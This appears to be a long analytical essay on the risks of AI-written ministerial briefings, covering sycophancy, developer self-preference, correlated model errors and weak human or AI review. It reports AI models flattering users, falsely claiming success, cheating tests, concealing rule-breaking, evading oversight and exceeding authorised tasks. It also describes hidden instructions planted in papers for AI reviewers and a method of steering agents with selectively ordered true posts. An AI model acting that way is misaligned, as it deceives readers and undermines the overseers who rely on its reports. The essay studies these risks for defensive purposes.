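Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell readers what they appear to want to hear, is the closest model equivalent to the behaviour of Prendergast's yes-men. Preference training seems to encourage it. *PARROT* (2025) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 choices between pairs of answers, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%. The effect on any one choice is modest, but training uses a great many choices.

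Open flattery would be easy to spot in a briefing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists less obvious forms, including omitting a concern because it would be uncomfortable to raise and matching the user's apparent certainty. If the model has inferred that the minister wants to extend the trial, it might leave out the 16% figure or describe the results more confidently than a sample of 90 people justifies. She would have no reason to suspect flattery in either case.

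On plain questions of fact, newer models have become much better at resisting this pressure. *PARROT* put multiple-choice questions to 22 models, once neutrally and once with a supposed authority asserting a wrong answer. GPT-4 followed the authority 80% of the time, and GPT-5 4% of the time. A current model would therefore have a good chance of correcting a minister who wrongly insisted that the error rate was 4% for everybody.

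But much of a briefing consists of judgments that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as whether the claimants' letters deserve a paragraph. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that larger models and further training could increase sycophancy on subjective questions. It also tests three ways a user can reveal a political leaning: contested words, loaded premises and personal background. An official who types "How do we keep catching benefit cheats?" reveals something about the answer he wants, even if he thinks he is only asking a question.

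A model that remembers earlier conversations can learn more about its reader's views. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Participants read explanations of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, and rated how closely each matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a person's views only when the model could infer them. The study was small, and people may be poor judges of whether a text leans their way, but it suggests that letting a model remember a minister's conversations removes some of its advantage over the official who overheard her in the corridor.

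Few of these studies compare models with people, but Cheng and colleagues (2025) did so in their ELEPHANT test of 11 models. When people asked for personal advice, the models protected the asker's self-image about 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. However, those respondents were mostly strangers on the internet who had nothing to gain by being kind. An official whose promotion depends on the minister might be much more tactful, so we can't conclude that models flatter ministers more than staff do.

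An office can at least test whether a model tailors its notes to the reader's views. It could give the model the same file twice, describing the reader first as a supporter of the trial and then as an opponent, and compare the notes. That test would be hard to run on an official who knows who the minister is.

### Favouring the developer and other AI

Departments increasingly need briefings about AI companies, including the one that made the model writing the briefing. The briefing might favour that company even if no one told the model to do so, because the company supplies some of the model's training data and instructions.

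Lehr and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that four widely used models mostly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, rather than those of competitors, in word-association tasks. The preference also appeared when the models evaluated security software proposals and medical chatbots, both of which a government might buy.

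The effect seems to depend on which model the system takes itself to be. It vanished when the researchers queried the models through the developer interface, where the models often didn't identify themselves correctly. When the researchers told one model that it was another, its preference changed to match the false identity. A department could therefore check a briefing about suppliers by changing the names, running the briefing again and seeing whether the recommendation changed.

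Models can also favour text because of how it sounds. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can detect authorship from subtle clues that a human reviewer wouldn't check. They cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models better at recognising their own summaries also rated them more highly. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, research papers and films from descriptions written by people or by AI. The models tended to choose the items AI had described, more strongly than human judges did.

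In the benefit case, the supplier's results might come in fluent AI-written prose while the claimants' letters are handwritten. A model biased towards text like its own could give the supplier's material more space. Officials also prefer well-written submissions, and they have loyalties to their own departments and former employers. But a minister can ask which firm an official used to work for, and she may not think to ask about the model's bias.

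These experiments measured choices and ratings, so we don't know how much those preferences affect what an AI includes in a two-page note. But they do undermine the assumption that an AI has no favourites because it has no career.

### Sources written to mislead the summarizer

People who want to influence a government have long tried to reach its advisers. Ana Montes, who analysed Cuba for the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years until her arrest in 2001. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the identities of the agency's Soviet agents to Moscow. The agency's inspector general later found that officers had passed on reports from agents they knew or suspected Moscow controlled, without warning the policymakers who read them.

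Nobody can bribe a model, but anyone whose writing reaches it can try to influence its output. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers. Some, in white text or in letters too small for people to notice, told the reviewer to give only a positive review. If a company hid instructions in its response to a consultation, the official would see an ordinary document, but the model would also receive the instructions.

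Filtering out hidden text wouldn't stop a subtler method that uses only true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that selects accurate posts about a news event and orders them to suggest a claim that none of them establishes. Other models, acting as analysts, then read the posts, summarised what had happened and assessed the claim.

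One of their examples comes from the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts mentioned a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, early in the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although nothing in its input gave the order of the deaths.

The researchers did this with 1,090 rumours from six events. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the suggested claim more than 65% of the time. Acceptance still exceeded 50% when the researchers took a majority vote of five runs, or had another model review the five reports alongside the original posts. The arrangement of the posts mattered a lot. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full system got 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single model following one prompt.

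Some of the accepted claims may have been true. One rumour was that the gunman in a 2014 Ottawa shooting had converted to Islam. He had, and the posts in that example mentioned reports of a conversion. A model that accepts this claim goes further than the evidence strictly allows, but it doesn't mislead anybody about the gunman. The experiment also used simulated social-media feeds, which are much easier for an outsider to influence than a minister's file.

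However, a minister's file contains material from parties with an interest in the decision, such as the supplier's test results and letters from campaign groups. The supplier could mislead the model using only true statements. It could report a low overall error rate, then describe improvements to the software, and leave the model to infer that the improvements caused the low rate. A human official might make the same inference. In the Iraq case, a single source, Curveball, misled a large staff of trained analysts with fabricated claims.

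The main difference is probably the effort and risk involved for an attacker. Recruiting somebody like Montes takes years, gives access to one desk and carries a risk of prison. Hu and colleagues used one fairly small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to arrange the posts, and the same method worked on models from four families. An attacker who finds wording that works can put it wherever models might read it.

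Defenders can also use automation, such as a monitor Hu and colleagues tested that checks whether any individual post directly supports a claim. When the models received its assessment, their decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. Hu and colleagues present the monitor only as a proof of concept.

### False reports about the model's own work

A briefing also contains claims about how its writer produced it. A minister who reads "All annexes reviewed, no further concerns" will take it to mean that a person or a model has looked at all 400 pages of the annexes. If the model stopped at page 200, that sentence could do more harm than a mistake about any one finding.

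Developers test for this sort of falsehood and publish some of the results in system cards, their reports on new models. Bowkis and colleagues cite two examples from 2026. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. The testers chose impossible tasks because an honest model would have to report failure, so the rates on ordinary work are likely to be much lower.

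Anthropic has also reported progress on honesty. *Section 4a*, a digest of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports large drops in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same digest, reports that Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time on MASK, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. MASK tests whether pressure makes a model assert things it otherwise treats as false.

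When researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity while it was breaking rules, they regularly found signs of concealment, even when its written reasoning showed none. This weakens the sceptic's argument that overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning to show what an official would have kept private. The testers found no coherent misaligned goals, but they thought some risk remained.

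OpenAI's recent results are less reassuring. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that the company acknowledged its released flagship, GPT-6 Astra, still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had not accurately disclosed its actions in some tests, and that the company described it as more deceptive than its predecessor. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet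 the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users about its work.

Part of the difficulty was a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports Jain's comment that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A department would want that improvement in a tool that reads 400 pages, but a more persistent model may also be less willing to stop and report that it can't finish. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and use further training to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That training could make the model's reports honest or only make false ones harder to detect, depending on how well the people and systems giving the rewards can tell the difference.

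These results support part of the case that an AI summarizer could be misaligned. Current models sometimes misreport their work, and a reader would reject the goal of making an unfinished task look finished. That makes the invented 5% chance in the earlier Bayesian example look less far-fetched for a model's reports on its own work. But a model can falsely claim success because training rewarded similar claims, without having a lasting aim. None of the tests shows a model slanting reports on hospitals or benefit trials to gain influence. Staff also claim to have read papers they only skimmed, and the system cards give no human rate of misreporting for comparison.

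None of these studies, system cards or news reports describes a deployed briefing system that deliberately misled its readers. GPT-6.1 Astra failed in OpenAI's tests, and the company held it back. But those testers were looking for deception and could compare the model's account with what it had actually done. A minister's office usually has only the finished note, which doesn't show whether an omission was deliberate or accidental.

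## Whether errors cancel out or line up

Governments catch many mistakes without planning to, because two people who read a file separately tend to make different ones. A minister comparing two notes loses some of that protection if the same model, or two similar models, wrote both. The more the models' mistakes overlap, the more protection she loses, and researchers have begun to measure that overlap.

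### What ten advisers are worth

Suppose ten advisers each estimate how often the fraud-check system wrongly flags claimants with fluctuating illnesses. Each is typically off by 4 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by only 1.3 points, because most of the errors cancel out. If nine advisers copied the tenth, the average would be off by the full 4 points.

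Most real groups fall somewhere in between, depending on the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one adviser's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. Call it ρ, since *c* already stands for the share of misleading briefings that somebody catches. If *n* advisers have the same error variance σ² (the average squared error) and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

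$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1+(n-1)\rho)$$

The average of *k* independent advisers would have variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent advisers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten advisers are worth about 3.6 independent ones at ρ = 0.2, and about 1.2 at ρ = 0.8. In the example, their average would typically be off by 2.1 points in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Adding more advisers soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.8, even a thousand advisers are worth only about 1.25 independent ones.

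The formula assumes that the advisers' guesses aren't biased in one direction overall. If they all tend to guess low, the average will tend to be low too. The formula also applies only to numbers, and the worst fault in a briefing may be a missing table, which averaging can't fix.

### Fifty offices and one model

Suppose 50 offices each get a briefing on whether a new AI system is safe to use across government. Each briefing has a 2% chance of leaving out a particular test result that should change the decision. On average, one office is misled (50 × 0.02), whether the offices have separate writers or share one model.

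The same average error rate can carry very different risks of misleading many offices at once. If 50 writers err independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one office gets a misleading briefing, but only a 0.3% chance that five or more do. If one model writes all the briefings and always makes the same choice, there is a 98% chance that no office gets a misleading briefing and a 2% chance that all 50 do.

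Oversight often relies on one office noticing what another missed. Suppose each office whose briefing includes the test result has a 5% chance of mentioning it to the others in time. With independent writers, a misled office would hear about the result from another office about 91% of the time, so the expected number of offices that stay misled falls from 1 to about 0.09. With the shared model, it stays at 1, because no office has the result to mention. The share of misleading briefings, *m*, is the same in both cases, so testing accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

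Sharing a model can also be safer if any one of the 50 offices could cause a disaster by switching the system on. The government should then care most about whether any office gets a misleading briefing, which happens 2% of the time with the shared model and 64% of the time with independent writers. Sharing a model is still riskier when offices are supposed to check one another.

Whether errors line up also matters only where several offices need the same facts. The benefit trial mainly concerns one minister. She is no worse off if the transport department uses the same model as her own department, but she is if the finance ministry and the auditors use it to examine her trial.

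### How alike models' mistakes are

Real models fall between the two extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have given 33%. On another set, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably fall for them too, so part of each gap is not specific to models.

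The same researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to deciding what belongs in a briefing, and compared the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation in forecasting. He had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

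Both figures probably overstate how similar the models are. If an event doesn't happen, everyone who gave it a 50% chance errs in the same direction, even if they reached that number independently. Similarly, if the person rating a CV was unusually harsh, every model will look too generous.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one company). The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Changing the prompt or the randomness setting made little difference.

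All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were right on 90.9% of those. The panel scored 72% overall, so unanimous answers were more likely to be right. But nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong, and these models were wrong on about one in eleven of the questions they agreed on.

Two other studies give similar estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product information for online shops. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for ten models with the measured correlation.

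| Study | Task | Correlation of errors | Worth of ten such models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, different families | Checking product information | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, different companies | Rating CVs | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Spiro | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |

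We can use these figures to revisit the 50 offices. If each briefing has a chance *p* of an error and the errors have correlation ρ, then once one office has the error, the chance that another has it too is

$$p + \rho(1-p)$$

With *p* = 2% and Kohli's correlation of 0.39, this comes to 40%. If every office used a different model and one briefing omitted the test result, we would expect about 20 of the other 49 to omit it as well. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's models were wrong on roughly a third of the questions, and errors that occur only 2% of the time may not be as strongly correlated.

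### Better models, more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a stricter measure, which counted only agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group.

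Better models can still improve advice when their errors become more correlated, but the benefit depends on how an office uses them. Suppose the error rate of two models halves from 2% to 1%, while the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance that both make the same error is *p* times the expression above, which is about 0.8% before and after. Almost all the mistakes that disappear are ones the other model would have avoided. An office that relies on one model therefore gets half as many errors, while an office that compares two models to catch errors gains almost nothing.

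All of these studies used older models. If the trend has continued, current models probably make fewer mistakes and share more of them.

Most of the tests also asked for a short answer that somebody could mark, unlike a briefing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. For example, many models compared time to a river.

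Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. Even answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, score about 70% on this measure. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Some of the effect remains, since very similar pairs were still two to three times as common as among answers with different ideas.

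A more basic problem with using this measure for briefings is that two accurate notes on the same file should resemble each other. Their similarity is worrying only if both leave out the table about fluctuating illnesses, and none of these studies tested for shared omissions of that kind.

### Whether a second company's model helps

A government could require its departments to buy from different companies. The evidence suggests this would help, but less than you would expect from the number of suppliers. In the two question sets that Kim and colleagues examined, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than pairs from different companies, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy. Among the small models that made numerical estimates, those from the same family weren't detectably more alike than those from different families.

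The benefit was clearer in *SynthAVE*, where errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, advisers from one family are equivalent to at most 1.9 independent advisers, however many there are, while advisers from different families are equivalent to at most 2.9.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. A department that bought one to check the other would have had hardly any check, and could have discovered this only by comparing their answers.

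A hiring simulation in the same paper gives a better idea of how much using different models can help. Each firm used a model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got none, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent.

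Deciding which findings go into a two-page note is a similar task. Based on these numbers, if offices used different models, many findings that a single model would have left out of every office's note would reach at least one office, but a substantial share would still reach none. Some of those findings would deserve to be left out, as some of the applicants presumably did.

The simulation by Kim and colleagues also supports the sceptic on one point. Firms were better at hiring the best applicants when they used the newest models than when they used a random mixture, even though the newest models were more alike. An office that switches to a worse model just to be different may lose more than it gains.

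How an office combines the answers matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the majority got wrong. With 15 attempts at each multiple-choice question, some of those right answers may have been luck.

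Kohli's panel also did no better than its best member, although in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge. An office usually doesn't know in advance which model will be best for its work, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice. But reporting only the vote would be a mistake. If 14 models recommend extending the benefit trial and one objects because of a table in an annex, the minister needs to know about the table.

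### People share mistakes too

The comparison so far has assumed that human writers work independently, which favours staff. Officials train together, read the same newspapers and copy one another's paragraphs. In many governments, one team writes the agreed wording on a subject and every other office repeats it. If 50 offices paste in the same sentence, any error in it appears in all 50 briefings, and having a model write that sentence would not make their errors more correlated. The Iraq briefings show how far a single source's claims can spread, even in an organisation with many analysts.

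Kohli reports effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for people on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. If the human panels also had nine members, the correlation between people's errors was only about 0.07 to 0.15.

However, this comparison favours people. The correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a misconception that most of them shared would have counted as correct. People who answer questions for a study are also likely to be more independent than officials who clear each other's drafts. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, which may not be comparable with his own figure for models.

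Shared human errors can also last a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. They shared this belief even though they worked in different universities and countries and could build their reputations by proving a colleague wrong. Physicists eventually gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. More opinions from physicists with the same training would probably not have changed their minds.

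Models may have learned some of their shared mistakes from human writing. Spiro compared how far people and models overestimated the chances of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. With only five areas, that could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with models having learned common human misjudgements. If they did, an official who checks a model's note may find its mistakes reasonable.

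Spiro also looked for influence in the other direction and found no clear sign that models had changed the forecasts of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Those forecasters were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. The test was too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

A shared AI model therefore does the most damage when it replaces people who used to examine the evidence separately, particularly in institutions meant to challenge one another, such as a finance ministry, an audit office and a parliamentary committee. It changes little if every office was already repeating one team's view.

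### Fixing a shared error once

Sceptics reasonably reply that a single correction can fix every instance of a mistake that one model makes 50 times, while 50 different mistakes by 50 officials have to be found and corrected one by one.

A shared mistake may even be easier to find. Suppose a briefing gives the wrong date for a law, and each office that receives it has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the error. If one model makes the same mistake in briefings for 50 offices, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 92%, compared with 5% for a mistake that appears in only one office's briefing.

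This works for mistakes that a reader can see on the page or already knows about, but much less well for a missing table. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of noticing the gap, there is only about a 5% chance that any of 50 readers will notice it. In the earlier example, offices with independent writers could tell a misled office about the missing test result because their own briefings included it. With a shared model, only people who learned of the result some other way can do that.

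Somebody must also pass the correction on. An official who spots the wrong date will probably fix his own copy and leave the other 49 notes unchanged. The sceptic's reply holds only if there is a place to report such mistakes and a person with the authority to change the model's instructions or the source file. The decisions must also be reversible, since a corrected briefing won't help an office that has already acted on the first one.

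If an office has kept the source files, it can also rerun every affected briefing after the correction and see which conclusions change. But a government that sent one untested instruction to every office could fix one error and create another everywhere on the same day. In Zahraei and colleagues' experiments, the instruction that made GPT-4o more faithful made five other models less faithful. Trying the change first on files with known contents, or in a few offices, would reduce this risk.

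### Asking models to disagree

The sceptic can also have models argue opposite sides, one for extending the benefit trial and another for stopping it. This differs from asking the same question several times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that the random differences between one model's repeated answers were almost unrelated. Averaging can remove those differences, but not a mistake the model makes on every run. A model told to oppose the trial at least looks for different things, and might search the annexes for harm to claimants and find the 16%.

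Some evidence suggests that instructions can make models' answers more varied, though it comes from a study of metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Among answers that expressed a clear idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. So a new instruction may produce an argument that sounds different but draws on much the same material.

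For the benefit trial, this remedy would work if the models received the table and disagreed about how much weight to give it. It would fail if the file conversion had removed the table, since neither model could mention it. It could also fail if both models considered a sample of 90 people too small to discuss. In either case, the minister would read a lively debate about savings and legal risk, and might reasonably think she had heard every objection.

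If an office has another model decide which side won, that judge may favour the side that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model only 41%. Judges generally gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

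If the minister judges the debate herself, she still has to decide how much to trust the two sides' agreement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods for supervising AI through debate have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. When both models accept that the error rate is low, they may be making the same mistake.

A person who has read the file may therefore be a more useful second adviser than several more models. If he and the model were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, together they would be worth about 1.8 independent advisers. Ten models whose errors had a correlation of 0.65 would be worth about 1.5. The 0.1 is a guess, and it could hold only if he formed his view from the 400-page file before he saw the model's two-page briefing.

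## Who catches a misleading briefing, and who answers for it

An official who checks a model's note against the 400-page file needs time to read the file and a reason to do so. A model can write notes faster than anyone can check them, so officials can run out of time. The note may also have no author whom the minister could question or blame, which removes much of the reason to check it. Both problems make it less likely that somebody catches a misleading note before it does harm.

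### Ten checks a day

Suppose a reviewer can properly check ten notes a day and spots four out of five of the misleading notes he checks. Staff send him ten notes a day, one of them misleading. He checks them all, so a misleading note gets past him about once every five days.

The department then switches to a model whose notes are half as likely to be misleading, but which writes 100 a day. The reviewer still checks ten at random and sends on the other 90 unread. The table shows an average day.

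| Writer | Notes | Misleading notes | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model, same number of notes | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model, ten times as many notes | 100 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

In the last row, the department has halved its error rate but sends out 23 times as many uncaught misleading notes. This is partly because it sends out ten times as many notes, and partly because the share that are misleading and uncaught has risen from 2% to 4.6%.

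More generally, let *N* be the number of notes, *K* the number the reviewer can check, and *d* the share of misleading notes he catches when he checks them. If *m* is again the share of notes that mislead and *N* is at least *K*, the number he fails to catch is

$$m\,(N - dK)$$

If the model wrote 100 notes a day, it could mislead in only about 0.2% of them to keep the number of misleading notes at 0.2 a day, compared with 10% for the staff.

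The same model does better than staff when it writes only ten notes, so the damage comes from the extra notes, which a department doesn't have to commission. The reviewer could also choose his ten more carefully. If they included three of the five misleading notes, 2.6 would get through instead of 4.6.

The 90 extra notes may also be better than what they replace. A note that misleads junior ministers 5% of the time is probably an improvement if they used to make those decisions on an aide's hunch, but it's worse if they used to ring the official who knew the subject.

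Faster drafting can also do harm even if the number of notes stays the same, because some corrections arrive late, such as when a lawyer comes back from leave or a charity calls about a claimant. Suppose news of a problem with the benefit trial takes ten days on average to reach the department, with the same chance of arriving each day until it does. If the minister decides five days after the evidence comes in, she has a 39% chance of hearing the news first. If she decides after one day, the chance is about 10%. With a fixed deadline, however, a fast draft helps. If she decides on Friday, a note that is ready on Monday instead of Thursday gives colleagues most of the week to object.

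### How well people check AI text

The example assumes that the reviewer checks a model's notes as well as he checks an official's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checks, could make him worse at checking the model's.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. They changed it to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The study's automation bias rate of about 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it.

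Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors worse. The researchers give only descriptive figures because the data left after filtering didn't meet the usual statistical assumptions.

These experts had already reached their own answer, but an official who starts from the model's two-page briefing has not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews earlier findings that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own.

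The effort a correction takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer can fix a wrong date in a briefing in seconds, but fixing a missing finding may mean going back to the file and rewriting the recommendation.

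Much of this research may exaggerate the problem for officials, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of those nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. When experts did show automation bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker. A welfare official who checks a note on welfare probably resembles these experts, if he has the time and the file.

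An official who checks AI-written briefings may get worse at catching errors as the model improves. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, as Wolfe and colleagues showed for visual searches in 2005. A reviewer who has read 200 sound notes in a row may pay little attention to the next one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills that checking requires. An official who no longer writes notes himself may forget that suppliers tend to put bad results in annexes. Their position paper draws heavily on programming and other fields, so it is a plausible guess that the same skill loss happens with briefings.

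Review can also fail because there is too much to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything experts can't understand. They are mainly concerned with research inside AI companies, but their evidence comes from public code by 224 organisations, including many AI developers.

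Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Throughout, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. The share was usually about eight percentage points lower for changes that used AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But by June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes that used AI and 46% for the others.

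Reviewers may have been giving the same amount of attention as before, but spreading it over more code. With 2.8 times as much code and roughly 0.4 times as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be about the same, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had fewer problems. In a ministry, a similar change would be hard to notice because every note would still have a reviewer's name on it.

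### Having AI do the checking

Sceptics can reply that AI can check as fast as it writes. A second model could compare all 100 notes with their files overnight. If it caught 80% of the five misleading notes, only one would remain, and the reviewer could concentrate on the notes it flagged. Some AI researchers already work this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote one at OpenAI, known online as roon, who saw "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output.

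This should work well for mistakes that can be looked up. A program can check that every cited paper exists, which few officials have the patience to do. It works less well if the checker shares the author's faults, for instance because both models received a file without the table. If half the misleading notes have such a shared fault, and the checker catches 80% of the other half, three misleading notes a day still get through.

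An AI reviewer may also skip the checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how reviewers, apparently prompted language models, handled AI-drafted briefs for a client. The researchers had planted wrong figures in some of the briefs. (When they planted none, the drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, which supports the sceptic's case.) When the researchers correctly told the reviewers that 30% of drafts had errors, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client.

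When the researchers instead gave the error rate as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in nine of the 40 briefs. If 12 of the drafts were wrong, as a 30% rate implies, the reviewers missed three-quarters of them.

Based on the times stated in the prompt, over-trusting the author saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later, or 22.5% of the 600 minutes lost to each wrong figure. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a wrong figure took up less than about 95 minutes, and a false number in parliament will usually take up more of a minister's time than that.

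A department could therefore get a worse check by telling its AI reviewer how reliable the drafting tool is, and it may be better to say nothing. *Counting the Bandages* cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information about the code restored error detection, but warning the reviewer about it did not.

Bodkin and colleagues consider AI review a useful extra control, but see no reason to accept it as a substitute for human understanding until someone shows it is adequate. A ministry could test an AI reviewer on briefing notes with facts deliberately left out.

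### The match that never happened

A recent British case shows how hard it can be to correct a briefing even when many people are responsible for it. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a local safety group on a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group recommended that Maccabi's fans get no tickets. A police report to the group mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee traced this error to a search with Microsoft Copilot.

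Cooke's dates show that the group decided to ban the fans on 16 October, after oral briefings. The written report came eight days later, for a meeting meant to consider the question afresh. Yet Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* and an article by Fox, a lecturer in police studies, link the invented match to the decision to ban the fans.

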